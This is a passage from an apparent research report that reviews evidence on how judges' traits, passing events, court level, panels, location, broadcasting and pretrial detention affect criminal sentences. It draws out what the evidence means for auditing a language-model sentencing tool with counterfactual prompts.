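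Noise among judges also affects how to interpret comparisons with AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared language models' sentences with the average sentence from a group of judges. Every model was closer to that average than the judges typically were, which the paper takes as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately. But averaging only cancels out noise, so any bias the judges share remains in the benchmark.

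### Do judges' traits predict severity?

*Judicial Politics and Sentencing Decisions* (Cohen and Yang, 2017), the largest study of judges' traits, covers 549,604 federal defendants and about 1,400 judges between 1999 and 2015. It uses the appointing president's party as a proxy for a judge's politics. Republican appointees gave sentences 2.4 months longer (about 4% of the average sentence) than Democratic appointees in the same court. For Black defendants, the gap was about five months.

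To study unequal treatment, Cohen and Yang then added a fixed effect for every judge. This removes differences in judges' general severity, including any average difference between the parties, so the estimates reflect how the same judge treats different defendants. The gap between Black and other defendants was 3.0 months larger under Republican appointees than under Democratic ones. Republican appointees also gave women 2.1 months less, relative to men, than Democratic appointees did. The 3.0-month difference in the racial gap grew to 4.8 months after *Booker*, when judges had more freedom.

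The judges' own race, gender and prosecutorial experience did not fully explain these results. Prosecutors and defence lawyers may have contributed a little, since Black defendants before Republican appointees also had slightly higher official offence levels. The matched sample included only about half of all federal cases and overrepresented serious ones, so the effects might be smaller in minor cases.

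The evidence that a judge's gender affects sentences is weaker. In the first years after *Booker*, female judges gave sentences about 1.2 months shorter than their male colleagues did. Yang reports the difference as 1.7 months, but that figure is the change from an earlier period, when female judges' sentences were about half a month longer. The gap had disappeared by the last period studied. Career history seems to affect how closely judges follow the guidelines more than how severe they are. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never worked under binding guidelines, were more likely than other judges to sentence below the recommended range, and also more likely to sentence above it.

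Other research compares whole courts. Crow and Goulette (2025), in *U.S. District Court Judicial Diversity*, examined how changes in the racial and gender make-up of federal district courts affected sentences for different groups of defendants, and found effects in both expected and unexpected directions. This evidence is weaker because a court that gains more women judges may change in other ways at the same time. Cohen and Yang make the same objection to earlier work that found no link between a court's partisan make-up and racial disparities in its sentences.

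A judge's gender may matter more in combination with the defendant's. Eren, Hjalmarsson and Ozturk (2026), in *Judicial Gender Match in Juvenile Courts*, studied more than 20,000 decisions by 84 judges in South Carolina, where judges rotate between courts and defendants have little control over which judge they get. Relative to male judges, female judges were 2.6 percentage points (18%) less likely to incarcerate girls than boys. The data can't show whether female judges were lenient towards girls, male judges were lenient towards boys, or both. Having a judge of the same gender also raised the rate at which children later finished high school in four years by 16%.

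This doesn't seem to be true of judges in general, since Eren and colleagues note that studies of adults in Texas and of criminal courts in India found no such effect. Juvenile judges in South Carolina have wide discretion and must consider the child's interests, which may let their sympathies affect the sentence more.

The Chinese evidence matters most for anyone using JudiFair, and it points to small effects of a judge's gender. In *Effect of Judges' Gender on Rape Sentencing*, Xia, Cai and Zhong (2019) collected all the rape sentences from 2012 to 2015 that courts had uploaded to China Judgements Online, the official database. They used software to estimate each judge's gender and corrected for likely errors in those estimates. They found no consistent difference between male and female judges, although panels with a majority of women gave shorter sentences. *Judges' gender and sentencing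 in China*, a study of district courts in two cities, also found negligible differences. It attributes this to the close working relationship between police, prosecutors and courts, which would leave an individual judge less room to act on personal views.

Both studies adjusted for recorded case facts rather than relying on random assignment, so some selection bias may remain. They also cover few offences or places. They give an auditor no reason to expect a large gender effect in a model trained on Chinese judgments, but a model could still acquire one from other text.

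The effect of a judge's age has more support outside mainland China. *Judges' characteristics and sentencing in Hong Kong* (Cheng, Ri and Chengchen, 2025) found that older judges were generally harsher, though more lenient towards older defendants. An analysis of Norwegian judgments by Lighthouse Reports, a journalism organisation, also found that older judges gave significantly longer prison sentences. The agreement is more interesting because Hong Kong and Norway have very different legal systems, but neither result is much evidence about judges in mainland China.

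### How much is left after traits

The federal data suggest that traits such as age, gender and career explain little of the difference between judges' sentences. An auditor who tests a model on only those traits therefore can't be fairly confident of having covered the judge's effect on the sentence.

Yang's study measures both the total difference between judges and the effect of judges' traits in the same courthouses, which allows a rough calculation of how much of the difference the traits explain. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the standard deviation of judge effects was 5.3 months, a variance of about 28. In her regression, Democratic and Republican appointees differed by about 1.3 months in that period. If the two groups are equally large, each group's average is 0.65 months from the overall average, which contributes a variance of about 0.4, or 1.5% of the total. Gender contributed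 about 1% in the years just after *Booker* and practically nothing later.

Party accounts for a larger share of the variance on Cohen and Yang's estimates. Allowing for the wider gap among Black defendants, sentences from the two parties' appointees differ by about three months on average, which would account for roughly 8% of the same variance between judges. The share would be about 14% if measured against the smaller disparity that Yang found in 2003–2005. These figures are crude because the two studies use different cases and adjust for different things. But even at 14%, more than four-fifths of the variance between judges is among judges appointed by the same party.

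Research on juries has reached a similar conclusion. *Down to the Last Strike* (2025) examined how the random selection of potential jurors affects convictions, and found that the effect remained after adjusting for the jurors' race, gender, age, income and party registration. The paper concludes that differences between people in the same demographic group, such as 30-year-old white men, matter more than researchers had recognised.

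Most of what makes one judge harsher than another must therefore come from things that these datasets don't record, such as views about what prison is for. JudiFair's labels cover the judge's traits but not their identity. If a model gives the same sentence whatever the judge's age and gender, an auditor can tell that it ignores those descriptions, but not whether it has learned the habits of particular judges from their past judgments. Testing that would require naming real judges in the prompts or comparing the model's outputs with individual judges' records, and both depend on courts publishing judges' names.

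Judges' traits are still worth testing even though their average effects are small. A model might have learned a much stronger association than real judges show, and the results on party and on juvenile courts suggest that effects can be concentrated among certain defendants.

### Passing events

The same judge may also sentence differently from one week to the next. Srinivasan studied how judges in Cook County sentence other felonies after sentencing someone for first-degree murder, using 117,915 of these other sentences by 56 judges from 2011 to 2022. He compared each judge's sentences before and after a murder sentencing with those of colleagues in the same courthouse who had sentenced no murderer around that time. Before the murder sentencing, the two groups' sentences were similar once he adjusted for the recorded facts. In the ten days after it, the judges who had sentenced a murderer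 gave sentences that were 97 days longer, or 13% of the average sentence.

Srinivasan thinks the cause is probably anchoring, with the long murder sentence pulling later ones upwards. The opposite effect was also plausible, since a burglary might look mild after a murder, and an earlier laboratory experiment had found a contrast effect of that kind. The increase was about twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race or in the seriousness of the charge. Because 76% of the people convicted of first-degree murder in the county are Black, Black defendants received more of the increase, which shows that an event unrelated to a defendant can produce a racial disparity.

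Three extra months is serious for the people affected, but only about 6% of defendants are sentenced in such a period, so the effect adds roughly six days to the court's average sentence. The study is also a working paper from a single county. Its design is good because it compares each judge's sentences with that judge's earlier ones and with those of colleagues, but other researchers would have to find the same pattern elsewhere before an auditor could treat it as general.

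The best-known claim about passing events is much weaker. In 2011 Danziger and colleagues reported that the share of favourable parole rulings in Israel started each session at about 65%, fell almost to zero and recovered after a meal break. Many people concluded that hunger makes judges harsher. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied the same year that the order of cases was not random, and that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, tended to come last before a break. Later critics added that favourable rulings take longer to make, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch would produce much the same pattern even if hunger had no effect.

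Fatigue or hunger may have some effect, but the original study doesn't establish one nearly as large as it reported. In *The Myth of the Hungry Judge*, Nogacki repeats a warning from the legal scholar Chatziathanasiou that the exaggerated version has been used as a dubious argument for using AI in legal decisions. Spamann has disputed other studies in this field, which linked judges' decisions to lost sleep and to outdoor temperature.

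Unlike hunger, earlier cases can affect a language model's sentences if the court's software handles several cases in one session, because the earlier ones remain part of the text that the model works from. Starting a new session for each case prevents this. An auditor can test for an effect like the one in Cook County by submitting the office theft once on its own, once after another theft and once after a murder.

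## How the level and composition of the court change the sentence

Random assignment lets researchers compare judges in the same courthouse, but cases do not reach different levels of court at random. The law sends more serious cases to higher courts, so those courts would give longer sentences even if every judge punished the same crime in the same way. This makes it much harder to establish whether the level of the court itself also affects the sentence.

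### Why higher courts give longer sentences

In China, primary courts try ordinary criminal cases. Under the National People's Congress' *Second Amendment to the Criminal Procedure Law* (2012), intermediate courts try national security cases, terrorism cases, and any case punishable by life imprisonment or death. The office theft carries a maximum sentence of three years, so it starts in a primary court.

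The rule depends on the possible sentence, not the one the court gives. A defendant who faced life imprisonment but received a fixed term still appears in the intermediate court's records, probably with a long term. Leaving out life and death sentences therefore doesn't remove the selection.

Appeals also bring grave cases to the high courts. Under the law as revised by the National People's Congress (2018), a defendant appeals to the court one level up, so many high court cases come from intermediate courts, which receive the gravest cases. An older text, the National People's Congress' *Criminal Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), requires a high court to review an intermediate court's death sentence even if the defendant does not appeal, and the Supreme People's Court to approve it. Hu and colleagues inferred court level from the name of the court, which does not distinguish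 a trial from an appeal. A prompt that places the office theft in a high court also describes a very unusual case, since even an appeal would normally go to an intermediate court.

These invented figures show how large a gap selection can produce. Each court sentences 100 people, and the higher court adds two months to the sentence the primary court would have given.

| | Primary court | Higher court |
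|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 90 cases, average 10 months | 20 cases, average 12 months |
| Serious cases | 10 cases, average 60 months | 80 cases, average 62 months |
| All cases | Average 15 months | Average 52 months |

The raw gap between the two courts' average sentences is 37 months. If the higher court had sentenced its cases as the primary court would have, its average would have been 50 months, so case selection accounts for 35 months of the gap and the court itself for two. Comparing the courts separately on minor and serious cases recovers the two-month difference.

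That comparison works only if "serious" means the same thing in both courts. If the higher court's serious cases involve larger sums or worse injuries than the primary court's, the remaining two months could also come from differences in the cases each court hears. Finer categories can account for those differences only if the data record them.

A change in the rules allows a better comparison because it moves similar cases from one court to another. The older text of China's Criminal Procedure Law also gave intermediate courts all cases with foreign offenders, according to the National People's Congress. The 2012 amendment dropped that category from January 2013. A researcher could compare foreigners' sentences for ordinary theft before and after the change, using Chinese defendants' sentences to account for general trends. Another revision may come soon, since NPC Observer's *Criminal Procedure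 Law of the People's Republic of China* lists a first deliberation planned for 2026.

### Offences that either court can try

England and Wales come closer to a like-for-like comparison. Magistrates' courts handle the least serious offences and the Crown Court the most serious, but "either-way" offences, including many thefts, can go to either. Cases are still not assigned at random, because the Sentencing Council's *Determining whether cases should be dealt with by a magistrates' court* tells magistrates to keep either-way cases unless, among other exceptions, the sentence would clearly exceed their powers. If they keep a case, a defendant who pleads not guilty can still choose a jury trial in the Crown Court.

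Sorsby (2024), in *Deciding to have a Crown Court jury trial for a theft offence*, studied that choice among 7,507 defendants charged between 2018 and 2020, excluding cases that magistrates had considered too serious to keep. Of these defendants, 725 chose the Crown Court and 6,782 stayed with the magistrates. She kept defendants in the second group even if magistrates later sent them to the Crown Court for sentencing, because removing them would have made the magistrates look more lenient.

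Among those convicted, 39% of the defendants who had chosen the Crown Court went straight to prison, compared with 29% of those who had stayed in the magistrates' court. Their prison sentences averaged 284 days, compared with 133. Both differences remained statistically significant after Sorsby adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and previous convictions, although she does not report how large the adjusted differences were.

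The gap in sentence length is large but based on few people. About 55% of the Crown Court group, or roughly 400 defendants, were convicted, and about 155 of them went to prison. Sorsby also could not adjust for the type of theft. Defendants accused of stealing more may have been readier to insist on a jury, which would make Crown Court sentences longer regardless of how severe the judges were. Late guilty pleas could have had the opposite effect, because a guilty plea normally reduces the sentence and Sorsby thinks many defendants changed their plea after choosing the Crown Court.

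An older study, *Magistrates' Court or Crown Court?* (Hedderman and Moxon, 1992), compared the two courts within each category of offence and also counted more severe sentences among the costs of a Crown Court trial. Both studies point to harsher sentences in the Crown Court, but neither can show that magistrates would have given the same defendant a lighter sentence.

*The Crown Court Effect*, a teaching note on this problem, calls it "practically impossible" to solve with existing sentencing data. The ideal study would give magistrates and Crown Court judges the same hypothetical cases, but it would need permission from the Judicial Office, which the note describes as opposed to research on sentence severity. The note suggests instead asking prosecutors to estimate the chance of prison in each court for the same offence. Their answers would show what experienced observers expect, but those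 expectations may be based on the same unequal caseloads.

Sorsby's study also shows how a procedural factor can contribute to an ethnic disparity. Black defendants were 41% more likely than white defendants to choose the Crown Court. If that court is harsher, they would receive longer sentences on average even if each court treated Black and white defendants alike. An audit that held the court fixed and changed only the defendant's ethnicity would not detect this disparity.

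### When the limits change

Until May 2022, magistrates could impose at most six months in prison for a single offence. The government then raised the limit to twelve months for either-way offences, later returned it to six, and raised it again in November 2024. After the first increase, magistrates sent 21% fewer defendants to the Crown Court for sentencing, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Structural Criminal Court Reform)* (2026).

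These changes could be useful for research, but comparing average sentences before and after them is misleading. Suppose magistrates have two cases, with sentences of 2 and 4 months, and the Crown Court has three, with sentences of 9, 20 and 31 months. The averages are 3 and 20 months. A higher limit then lets magistrates take the 9-month case, and they impose the same sentence. The magistrates' average rises to 5 months and the Crown Court's to 25.5, so both courts look harsher although nobody's sentence has changed. A sound study would follow the kind of case that moved and check whether its sentences changed back when the limit returned to six months.

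The Ministry of Justice's current reforms would keep about 25,000 more cases a year out of the Crown Court. Its forecast of their effects assumes that sentencing decisions will stay the same. If Sorsby's gap is caused by the court, that assumption is wrong for some defendants, and the forecast of the prison population is probably too high.

In October 2026 the government dropped its plan for more judge-only trials in the Crown Court, except in complex fraud and financial cases. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026) confirms that it kept the longer sentencing powers for magistrates and the proposal to give courts the final say over where a case is heard. That proposal would end defendants' choice of court, which Sorsby studied. It would also move defendants who would have chosen the Crown Court into magistrates' courts, which would allow a better test of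 how the level of court affects sentences than comparing people who chose differently.

### Juveniles in adult courts

American states can send some defendants under 18 to adult criminal court. *Punishing Violent Youths* compared 557 violent young offenders in Pennsylvania, including 138 whom judges had transferred to adult court. The adult courts punished those 138 more harshly than the juvenile courts punished the rest, although some earlier research had found adult courts to be lenient.

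This is weaker evidence about court level than the English study because judges presumably transferred the defendants they considered most dangerous or least likely to reform. Juvenile and adult courts also work under different laws with different purposes, so the law itself would produce part of any gap in punishment, even if the defendants were identical.

Other American researchers avoid the second problem by staying within the adult courts. In *The juvenile penalty*, Kurlychek and Johnson compared juveniles with young adults in Pennsylvania's criminal courts. Their later study, *Transferred Juveniles In The Era Of Sentencing Guidelines*, matched the two groups more closely and added Maryland. Using only adult courts makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that any difference comes from being a transferred juvenile, not from the court's level.

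Florida State University's *Doctoral Candidate Finds Juveniles Transferred to Adult Courts Receive Longer Incarceration Sentences* reports a study by Lehmann, who found that transferred juveniles were less likely than adults to go to prison but received longer terms when they did. He suggests that judges may treat the transfer itself as a signal that the defendant deserves a longer term, in which case the choice of court might still affect the sentence. Selection could also explain some of the difference, because if judges keep the less serious young offenders out of prison, those they do imprison will have committed worse crimes on average.

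A similar signal could operate in China, where a judge in an intermediate court knows that someone has already considered the case grave enough for life imprisonment and might start from a higher figure. But this is speculation, and the evidence that court level changes sentences is thin everywhere. The best evidence is one English study of theft, with about 155 prison sentences in the smaller group. No study here put the same case before two levels of court, and none used Chinese data. An auditor who finds that a model gives longer sentences in higher courts should therefore not assume that it has copied a real habit of judges, because it may only have learned which cases go to which courts.

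### Panels and lay members

The number of judges also depends on the case. The older Chinese text from the National People's Congress requires a panel of three for first trials in primary and intermediate courts, made up of judges alone or of judges and lay assessors. A single judge may sit only when a primary court uses its summary procedure. Single judges therefore tend to receive simpler cases, so shorter sentences from them are weak evidence that sitting alone affects the sentence.

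In theory, panels should make sentences more uniform without making them longer or shorter on average. In the previous section's invented courthouse, the judges' true severity had a standard deviation of about 1.7 months. If panels of three were drawn at random from a large pool of such judges, and each panel imposed the average of its members' independent views, the standard deviation between panels would be 1.7/√3, or about one month. This benefit disappears if two members follow the third.

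English magistrates usually sit in threes, according to the Ministry of Justice, yet *The Crown Court Effect* describes them as less consistent than Crown Court judges, though it gives no figures. Magistrates are also less experienced, and most are lay volunteers, so a comparison with the Crown Court mixes the effects of level, panel size and professional training. The gap Sorsby reports could come from any of the three. Xia and colleagues found that panels with a majority of women gave shorter sentences for rape, but this concerns the panel's makeup rather than its size. An auditor therefore can't tell from this evidence whether to expect a human sentence to change when assessors are added or one judge replaces a panel.

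### Where the court sits

Sentences clearly differ between places, but most published figures are not adjusted for the seriousness of the cases. The Justice Gap's *Postcode sentencing* reports that magistrates in Cumbria sent women to prison in 2.7% of cases in 2011, four times the rate in areas such as Lincolnshire and Wiltshire. All three counties are largely rural, so classifying courts only as urban or rural would miss this difference. The same article cites a 2007 government study that found adults who had committed similar offences were treated differently.

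The choice of measure can change which place looks harsher. The *Wales sentencing and custody factfile* reports that between 2010 and 2017 the Crown Court imprisoned a larger share of offenders in Wales than in England in 11 of 12 offence groups. But the average prison sentence in 2017 was shorter in Wales, at 13.4 months compared with 17.2 in England. Both can be true if Welsh courts lower their average by giving short prison terms more often to people who would have avoided prison in England. An audit of location that records only months in prison could therefore miss the greater use of prison in Wales, or even make Welsh courts look lenient.

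One study found that magistrates' courts in areas with more crime imprisoned a larger share of offenders. *Between Court Disparities in Sentencing* argues that a simple correlation cannot rule out other explanations, such as more serious cases or more repeat offenders in those areas. The English and Welsh figures do not include an estimate of the difference between urban and rural courts.

### Broadcasting

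The evidence on publicity comes from a stronger research design but concerns a different kind of decision. On 14 August 2002, Brazil's Supreme Court began broadcasting its deliberations live on television. Viewers can watch the judges read their votes, interrupt and argue, whereas Canada's Supreme Court televises only the lawyers' arguments and the judges' questions.

In *Television and Judicial Behavior*, Lopes (2018) analyzed 1,678 rulings from 1988 to 2015 on whether laws were constitutional. He expected judges to react to the likely audience, not to the cameras themselves. Challenges to federal laws affect the whole country and attract more attention than challenges to state laws, so he compared how rulings in the two groups changed after 2002. This difference-in-differences method removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

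The average vote on a federal law grew from 2.6 to 6.5 pages, while votes on state laws stayed at about 1.2. Votes on federal laws thus grew by 3.9 pages more than votes on state laws, or 2.2 pages more after Lopes adjusted for the year, the judge and features of the case and vote. Discussions of federal laws grew from 1.2 to 12.2 pages, and those of state laws from 0.3 to 2.5. Judges also became more likely to dissent in federal cases than the trend in state cases would predict. Lopes concludes that the judges behaved like politicians with free airtime.

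Hartmann, Almeida and colleagues (2017), in *A influência da TV Justiça no processo decisório do STF*, also found longer decisions and debates in a sample of 733 rulings by the full court. They compared the periods before and after television without a control group like Lopes's, so their result is more open to other explanations. Lopes's result has weaknesses too, because discussions of federal laws had already begun to lengthen in the late 1990s. He also suggests that judges shifted effort away from state cases, his control group, once the cameras arrived. If so, his comparison overstates the change in federal cases.

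The Brazilian evidence is good reason to think that an audience changes how judges argue. It does not show that an audience changes punishment, because these cases had no defendant to sentence. Hu and colleagues cite Lopes in support of testing procedural factors, but a study of real sentences would also have to account for selection wherever courts choose which trials to broadcast. A court might broadcast a notorious fraud and not an office theft, and the fraudster's longer sentence would then be due to the crime rather than the broadcast.

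## Detention and other measures before trial, and defence counsel

In New York in 2016, 2% of defendants whom judges released at their first court appearance later received a jail or prison sentence, compared with 40% of those who stayed in custody because the judge refused bail or they did not pay it (Koppel, Bergin and colleagues, 2022, *Examining the causal effect of pretrial detention on case outcomes*). Some of that gap must be selection, since the detained defendants had longer criminal records, but detention can also change what happens later in a case. Researchers can measure this effect better than that of court level because some American cities assign bail judges almost at random. The resulting studies are strong evidence that detention leads to more convictions, and weaker evidence that it lengthens the sentence for a given crime.

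### The five Chinese measures

The National People's Congress' *Criminal Procedure Law of China (2018)* provides for five compulsory measures.

| Measure | What it involves | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled appearance | A warrant obliges the suspect to appear | Police, prosecutors or court |
| Bail | The suspect stays free for up to 12 months, with a guarantor or a deposit, and needs permission to leave his city or county | Police, prosecutors or court |
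| Residential surveillance | The suspect stays at home for up to six months and needs permission to go out or meet anyone | Police, prosecutors or court |
| Detention | Police hold a suspect in an urgent case, for example when they catch him in the act | Police |
| Arrest | Longer custody while the case continues | Prosecutors or court; police carry it out |

Here, "arrest" translates 逮捕 and "detention" translates 拘留, which is closer to the moment when police seize a suspect. One English translation of the same law uses the two words the other way round, so an auditor who works in English should check prompts against the Chinese terms. Neither is the same as 拘役, a short custodial sentence that translators often call "criminal detention".

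In the office theft, police would normally detain the man first. They then have three days to ask prosecutors to approve his arrest, or seven in special circumstances. If they strongly suspect him of stealing repeatedly, in a gang or from place to place, they have 30 days. Prosecutors have another seven days to decide, so he could spend 37 days in custody before anyone outside the police has to approve it.

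That limit may soon change. On 2 November 2026 China's legislature began deliberating a 55-article amendment to the law, according to Xinhua's *China mulls amendments to Criminal Procedure Law to better protect rights* (2026). Chen Weidong, a law professor who has worked on every revision since 1996, discusses the draft in a magazine interview, *“禁止有罪推定”拟入法，有何影响？* (财经, 2026). The draft would cut the maximum from 37 days to 27 in ordinary cases.

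A suspect's poverty can affect which measure he gets. The authorities must consider his finances when they set a bail deposit. A guarantor can replace the deposit but needs a fixed home and a steady income. If the suspect can provide neither a deposit nor a guarantor, the authorities may put him under residential surveillance even though he qualifies for bail. If he also has no fixed home, the police can currently choose where he stays. The draft would end that practice for people without a home and require the authorities to use another measure, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The unemployed version of the office thief could therefore face a stricter measure than the salaried one, even if both were equally likely to turn up for trial.

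### Why arrest predicts the sentence

Arrest has three main conditions: there is evidence of a crime, the suspect is likely to be sentenced to fixed-term imprisonment or worse, and bail would not be enough to prevent dangers such as a new offence, interference with evidence or witnesses, retaliation or escape. Arrest is compulsory, without a separate finding of danger, for suspects who are likely to get ten years or more. The same applies to suspects who are likely to get any prison term and either have committed an earlier intentional crime or will not reveal who they are.

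English translations differ on the second condition. The translation above uses "punishable by" imprisonment, which would cover nearly every offence. Another translation, also of the law as revised by the National People's Congress in 2018, uses "likely to be sentenced to", which is closer to the Chinese. On that reading, prosecutors have to predict the sentence before they approve an arrest.

Because of that prediction, comparing the sentences of people who were and were not arrested shows almost nothing about the effect of arrest. Suppose prosecutors review ten theft suspects, expect six to go to prison and four to be fined, and arrest only the six. If every prediction is correct, only the arrested suspects go to prison, even though arrest has not changed any sentence. Adjusting for the value stolen and other facts in the published judgments would not fully solve the problem, because prosecutors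 read the whole file. Anything they noticed there that the judgment omits would still look like an effect of arrest.

Two legal factors can affect both custody before trial and the sentence. An earlier intentional crime can make arrest compulsory and justify a longer sentence. A guilty plea can make arrest less likely and the sentence shorter, because prosecutors must consider it when they assess danger and the court may lawfully grant leniency for it. Researchers would therefore normally hold the plea fixed. But if custody also pushes suspects into pleading guilty, holding the plea fixed hides part of the effect of custody.

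The significance of an arrest has also changed over time. Chen cites official figures showing that China's pretrial detention rate fell from 96.8% in 2000 to 50.12% in 2020. The 2022 figure was 26.7%, but it covers detention before prosecution and may not be strictly comparable. When almost everyone was in custody, little could be inferred from an arrest about how dangerous the authorities thought a defendant was, but now only a minority are arrested. In 2025 prosecutors received 1.75 million people for possible prosecution but reviewed only 950,000 for arrest, according to 第一财经. A language model trained mostly on recent judgments could therefore learn to treat arrest as a strong sign of a serious case, even if judges have never given it any weight.

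Researchers could also make use of the fall in detention. They could check whether sentences changed more in the kinds of case where prosecutors used to approve arrest and now usually do not than in those where practice stayed the same. They would have to allow for a large shift in the mix of crimes, since Chen reports that minor offences rose from 53.9% of cases in 2000 to 85.2% in 2025. Even so, this would be better evidence than comparing arrested and bailed defendants in Chinese judgments, because that comparison has no random element and a larger sample would only make it more precise, not more convincing.

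### How detention could change the outcome

In the United States, the best-known way that pretrial detention affects case outcomes is by leading defendants to plead guilty. In *Distortion of Justice* (2018), Stevenson quotes a Philadelphia public defender who has told too many clients that "you can wait it out or take the deal and get out". For someone facing a minor charge, a conviction today may do less harm than another month in jail waiting to prove their innocence.

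Detention can also weaken the defence. A detained defendant finds it harder to look for evidence or speak to a lawyer in confidence. Delay can help a released defendant, because witnesses forget and prosecutors sometimes drop charges, but a detained defendant waits in jail through every postponement. He may already have lost his job and home, which leaves him less reason to fight the case. Some of the extra convictions are just, though, because detention also makes it harder for guilty people to threaten witnesses or destroy evidence.

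Detention can also affect the sentence itself. A defendant on bail can show the judge that he has changed, for example by entering drug treatment. In the office theft, he could keep working and compensate the victim. A defendant in custody has fewer such chances. He may also come to court in handcuffs or prison clothes, which could make him look more like a criminal.

Finally, a judge may want the sentence to cover the time the defendant has already spent in custody. Suppose the man has spent ten months in custody for a theft that deserves eight. An eight-month sentence would show that the state held him too long, so the judge might give him ten. Under the Chinese draft, Xinhua reports, the authorities would have to release the suspect or change the measure when custody is about to exceed the likely sentence. This rule would give judges fewer occasions to lengthen sentences for that reason,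 though it isn't evidence that they often do.

Lawful credit for time served shortens the time left to serve but doesn't change the declared sentence. Under China's Criminal Law, each day in detention or arrest counts as one day of a prison term, so if the court sentences the man to eight months after three months in custody, he has five left to serve. Residential surveillance at a place the authorities choose earns half as much credit, so 60 days there count as 30 days of a prison term. The National People's Congress grants no credit for surveillance at home.

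An auditor should check whether a model is giving the declared sentence or the time left to serve. If it is giving the time left, it should subtract the time the defendant has already spent in detention. Credit for that time is no reason to change the declared sentence, so it cannot explain why a model gives detained defendants longer declared sentences.

Most of these routes depend on what the defendant does or loses while in custody. A counterfactual prompt that changes only the compulsory measure excludes those routes, because it keeps the plea, the evidence and the compensation fixed. It tests only how the model responds to the statement that the defendant was in custody. A model could pass this test even if detention does great harm to real defendants.

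### Evidence from bail judges

Philadelphia has six bail magistrates, who rotate through day, evening and night shifts. Most hearings take place by video and last a minute or two. Defendants get whichever magistrate is working when their paperwork is ready, and some magistrates set much higher bail than others. A different judge usually decides the case later, so the magistrate's severity is unlikely to affect the sentence directly.

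Suppose a strict and a lenient magistrate each see 1,000 defendants, and the two groups are alike at the start. After the hearings, 500 of the strict magistrate's defendants stay in jail, compared with 300 of the lenient one's. Courts later convict 540 of the strict magistrate's defendants and 500 of the lenient one's. The 200 extra detentions therefore appear to have caused 40 extra convictions, or 20 for every 100 extra people detained. This method avoids selection bias because it compares everyone who saw one magistrate with everyone who saw the other, rather than detained defendants with released ones.

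The result applies only to defendants whose detention depended on which magistrate they got, not to those every magistrate would have held. The method assumes that stricter magistrates are not more lenient towards some kinds of defendant, which is the assumption Sigstad tested. It also assumes that magistrates affect the outcome only through detention. Philadelphia's magistrates also decide who is eligible for a public defender, but Stevenson found no link between a magistrate's leniency and whether the defendant had one.

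Three other studies use the same design. *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) combined court and tax records, with much of the data also from Philadelphia. *The Unintended Impact of Pretrial Detention on Case Outcomes* (Leslie and Pope, 2017) used nearly a million cases from New York City. Koppel and colleagues studied 80,183 New York defendants and 63 judges, whose detention rates ranged from 17.7% to 50.6%.

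| Study | Effect of detention on conviction | Effect on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Stevenson | Up 13%, mostly through guilty pleas | 124 more days of incarceration (up 42%) |
| Dobbie and colleagues | Up, mainly through guilty pleas | Not a main result |
| Leslie and Pope | Up 13 percentage points for felonies | Longer |
| Koppel and colleagues | Up 24 percentage points | Jail or prison 35 percentage points more likely; length not studied |

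Stevenson's figure of 13% is relative to the usual conviction rate, and a rise of only 4.7 percentage points in guilty pleas accounts for most of it, so it is a smaller effect than 13 percentage points. Koppel and colleagues mistakenly describe Stevenson's figure as 13 percentage points in their review of earlier work, which makes the studies appear to agree more closely than they do.

Stevenson suggests that the assumption about consistent strictness may fail in some of the other studies, which would distort their estimates. The definition of detention also differs between studies. Stevenson counts defendants as detained if they fail to post bail within three days, as do Dobbie and colleagues, so someone who spends two days in jail counts as released. Koppel and colleagues count any detention after the first hearing. If even a short stay in jail makes people plead guilty, the three-day definition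 will understate the effect of detention.

The New York data also allow a rough check on selection. Before any adjustment, detained defendants were 38 percentage points more likely than released defendants to get a jail or prison sentence. Adjusting for charges, criminal records and other recorded facts reduced the gap to 30 points, as expected, since detained defendants averaged 5.6 earlier misdemeanour convictions and released defendants 1.2. The estimate based on judge assignment was 35 points, so the effect clearly does not disappear when detention depends on which judge a defendant happens to get. That estimate covers only borderline defendants, while the original gap covers everyone, so the three-point difference between them does not show how much of the gap is due to selection.

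Koppel and colleagues did not count sentences of time served as jail sentences, so their result does not simply reflect judges approving the days a defendant had already spent in custody. A judge could still impose a short jail term that happened to match those days, which would count as a jail sentence.

The evidence on sentence length is weaker, partly because detention changes who is convicted. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants would be convicted whether or not they were detained, with an average sentence of 12 months. Detention leads to ten more convictions in weaker cases, each with a three-month sentence. The average among convicted people falls from 12 months to 10.5, while the average across all 100 defendants rises from 6 months to 6.3. Both averages change even though the courts sentence the original 50 as before.

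Sentencing software usually deals with people like those 50, whose guilt is already settled. Stevenson's 42% increase doesn't isolate how much detention lengthens the sentence of someone the court would have convicted anyway, so an auditor should not expect a model to add 42% to a detained defendant's sentence. Release on time served explains only part of the increase, so Stevenson doesn't attribute all of it to defendants pleading guilty to go home.

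Stevenson mentions two other studies from the same period that found longer sentences for detained defendants, one of them by Leslie and Pope. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (2017), by Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, is the other and covers minor offences in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants there were about 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to go to jail than similar defendants who were released. Those two figures are adjusted for recorded facts rather than based on random assignment of bail judges, so they are more exposed to selection bias.

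Racial disparities in detention can also lead to disparities later in a case. Leslie and Pope estimate that higher detention rates explain 40% of the Black-white gap in how often courts send defendants to prison, and 28% of the Hispanic-white gap. As with the choice of the Crown Court, a counterfactual prompt that changes only the defendant's race would miss this part of the disparity.

It is hard to know how much of this applies to China. In the United States, detention mostly affects whether a defendant is convicted, but Chinese courts acquit so few people that custody can do little to raise the conviction rate at trial. It could still affect whether prosecutors drop a case, or what sentence a suspect agrees to. In about 85% of Chinese cases, the suspect now admits guilt and accepts punishment, and Chen says courts mostly adopt the sentence the prosecutor proposes. He worries that some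 suspects do not agree freely, and that some sign without their lawyer's knowledge. A suspect in custody might be more willing to accept a long proposed sentence, but the bail studies cannot test this because they all use American data.

### Appointed, private and absent counsel

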